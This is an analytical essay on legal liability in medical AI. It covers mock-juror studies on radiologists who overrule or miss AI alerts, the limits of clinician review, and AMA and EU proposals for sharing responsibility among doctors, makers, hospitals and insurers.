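Experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors who disagree with AI are right to worry about liability. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study in *NEJM AI*, first published in June 2025, in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented hypothetical malpractice cases to more than 1,300 participants. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent damage. If the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient. In another, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. If the AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient. In both cases, participants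 were less likely to side with the patient if the AI had also missed the abnormality.

Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. A hospital that installs an accurate system could therefore increase its radiologists' legal risk even if they miss fewer cancers.

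Part of the problem is that courts see only some of the doctor's decisions. Suppose an AI flags 100 brain scans that a radiologist considers clear, and five of them do show a bleed. If she overrules all 100 alerts, she is right 95 times, and those patients have no reason to sue. Any lawsuit would come from the five cases in which the AI was right. A juror who hears only that she ignored a correct warning may think her careless. Learning that 95 of every 100 such warnings are false would give the juror a reason to think otherwise. This fits another of the study's results, that fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate.

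In an earlier experiment on treatment decisions, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended standard or unusual care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Legal scholars had argued that following unusual advice would increase liability, but participants showed no similar preference for physicians who rejected such advice and gave standard care instead.

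In many countries, court-appointed experts rather than juries assess the doctor's conduct. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the American results may not apply there, and ran a randomised trial across countries to test this.

### A second look as legal protection

Bernstein's group then tested whether reviewing a scan twice could protect a radiologist from blame. In both versions of the story, the radiologist missed the same brain bleed after the AI had flagged the scan. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors found fault when the radiologist had reviewed the scan only once, compared with 53% when she had reviewed it twice.

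The second review made no difference to the patient. Jurors evidently gave credit for effort, which is reasonable, since negligence depends on the care taken and not the result. But this gives hospitals a legal reason to add a second review, whether or not it catches errors. The extra review also takes time, and AI was supposed to save time. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would reduce liability when it is the AI that misses the abnormality.

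All these experiments used invented cases. A real trial has expert witnesses, cross-examination and jurors who argue with one another, and many claims settle before trial. In October 2025 Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that no documented American malpractice case had yet centred on AI. (The TruDi suits are against companies.) The percentages are therefore poor predictions of how often doctors will lose. The direction of the effect is better supported, and doctors who know about it may change how they work even if the effect is small.

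Bernstein expects more "defensive medicine", in which doctors order extra scans to protect themselves. In the example of the 100 alerts, a frightened radiologist would order follow-up scans for all 100 patients, 95 of them unnecessary. She would also stop correcting the AI's false alarms, although that is part of her job.

Avoiding AI may not remain legally safe. The law professor Sara Gerke told Physicians Practice (2026) that AI could eventually redefine the standard of care. If most competent radiologists use a system that finds more cancers, a patient could argue that her radiologist was negligent not to use it.

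### Whether doctors can perform the duty

Toro-Tobon calls review by a clinician a flawed solution because it assumes that busy clinicians can reliably detect the errors of systems they can't inspect. Ashoo thinks the medical boards' expectation made sense in 2024 but doubts that it still does, given how many AI errors clinicians have missed in experiments. If they are right, the duty to check leaves doctors to take the blame for mistakes they could not have caught, and lets developers present the doctor's review as a safety feature without showing that it works.

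Defenders of the duty can reply that the law requires reasonable care, not perfect detection. A radiologist who examines a scan properly and misses a faint bleed has not necessarily been negligent, even if an AI flagged the scan. They are right about the law, but that is less comforting in practice, since more than half of the mock jurors still blamed the radiologist who had looked twice.

Those who would hold doctors liable for software errors can argue that often only the doctor knows about something the software doesn't, such as a recent fall or a forgotten allergy. If nobody had a duty to consider such facts, patients would be less safe. This is a good reason to require doctors to compare an output with what they know about the patient, but it doesn't justify holding them responsible for an error that nothing in the scan or the record would reveal.

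A further defence is that the threat of blame keeps people careful, but Liu and Wu's experiment with physicians found no sign of this.

The critique is therefore convincing against a general duty to catch an AI's mistakes, but much less convincing against duties to take specific steps. For example, a surgeon can touch an anatomical landmark to check the screen before relying on it, and a court can find out whether the surgeon did this.

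### Proposals to move responsibility

Doctors' organisations want others to carry more of the risk. In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). In November it called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA thinks a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires physicians to use a system should be responsible for harmful errors.

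The AMA has an obvious interest in protecting its members, but the principle behind its policy is sensible. An earlier version, quoted by Nashville Medical News, assigns liability to whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent the harm. Who that is depends on the error:

| Who would pay | Reason | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Knows the patient and makes the decision | May have no way to detect the error |
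| Maker | Knows the training data and can correct a fault for every user | The patient may be unable to prove a defect |
| Hospital | Chose the system and can test it locally | A small hospital may have too few cases to test it well |
| Maker's insurer | Can pay patients even if the maker goes bankrupt | Too few past claims to base premiums on |

A sepsis model's failures can fall under different rows. The maker is best placed to prevent harm if the model scores patients badly because the maker trained it on antibiotic orders. The hospital is best placed if the model works well but the hospital has set the alert threshold too high, and the doctor is best placed if the alert arrives but the doctor never examines the patient. A single injury may involve all three failures, and a court would have to divide the responsibility. Radiologists disagree about how to do this. In a European survey cited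 by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Moving liability to makers does little for patients who can't show what went wrong. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* explains that opacity makes it hard to establish whether an AI caused an error, and therefore whether the physician or the developer was at fault. The European Union has tried to address this in its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, so an injured person has to prove a defect but not negligence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the person has shown that it is likely. The maker can still try to rebut the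 presumption.

Hospitals find it hard to identify faults in opaque software, so they generally agree that its makers should monitor how it performs. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's risk. Each group would leave more of the monitoring to someone else. The FDA may also struggle to do it. Current and former employees told Reuters that one of the agency's main units for assessing AI lost about 15 of its 40 scientists in early 2025.

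Private contracts can undo any of these arrangements. According to Bettelheim, the developer of heart-screening software escaped liability in an Alabama case over a patient's death because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Some vendors use indemnification clauses, which can make the customer cover the vendor's losses from a lawsuit. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework targets these clauses. The framework has a similar gap, because it protects physicians who use a product "as intended". A maker could write instructions that require physicians to verify every output, and a physician who missed an error would then lose the protection.
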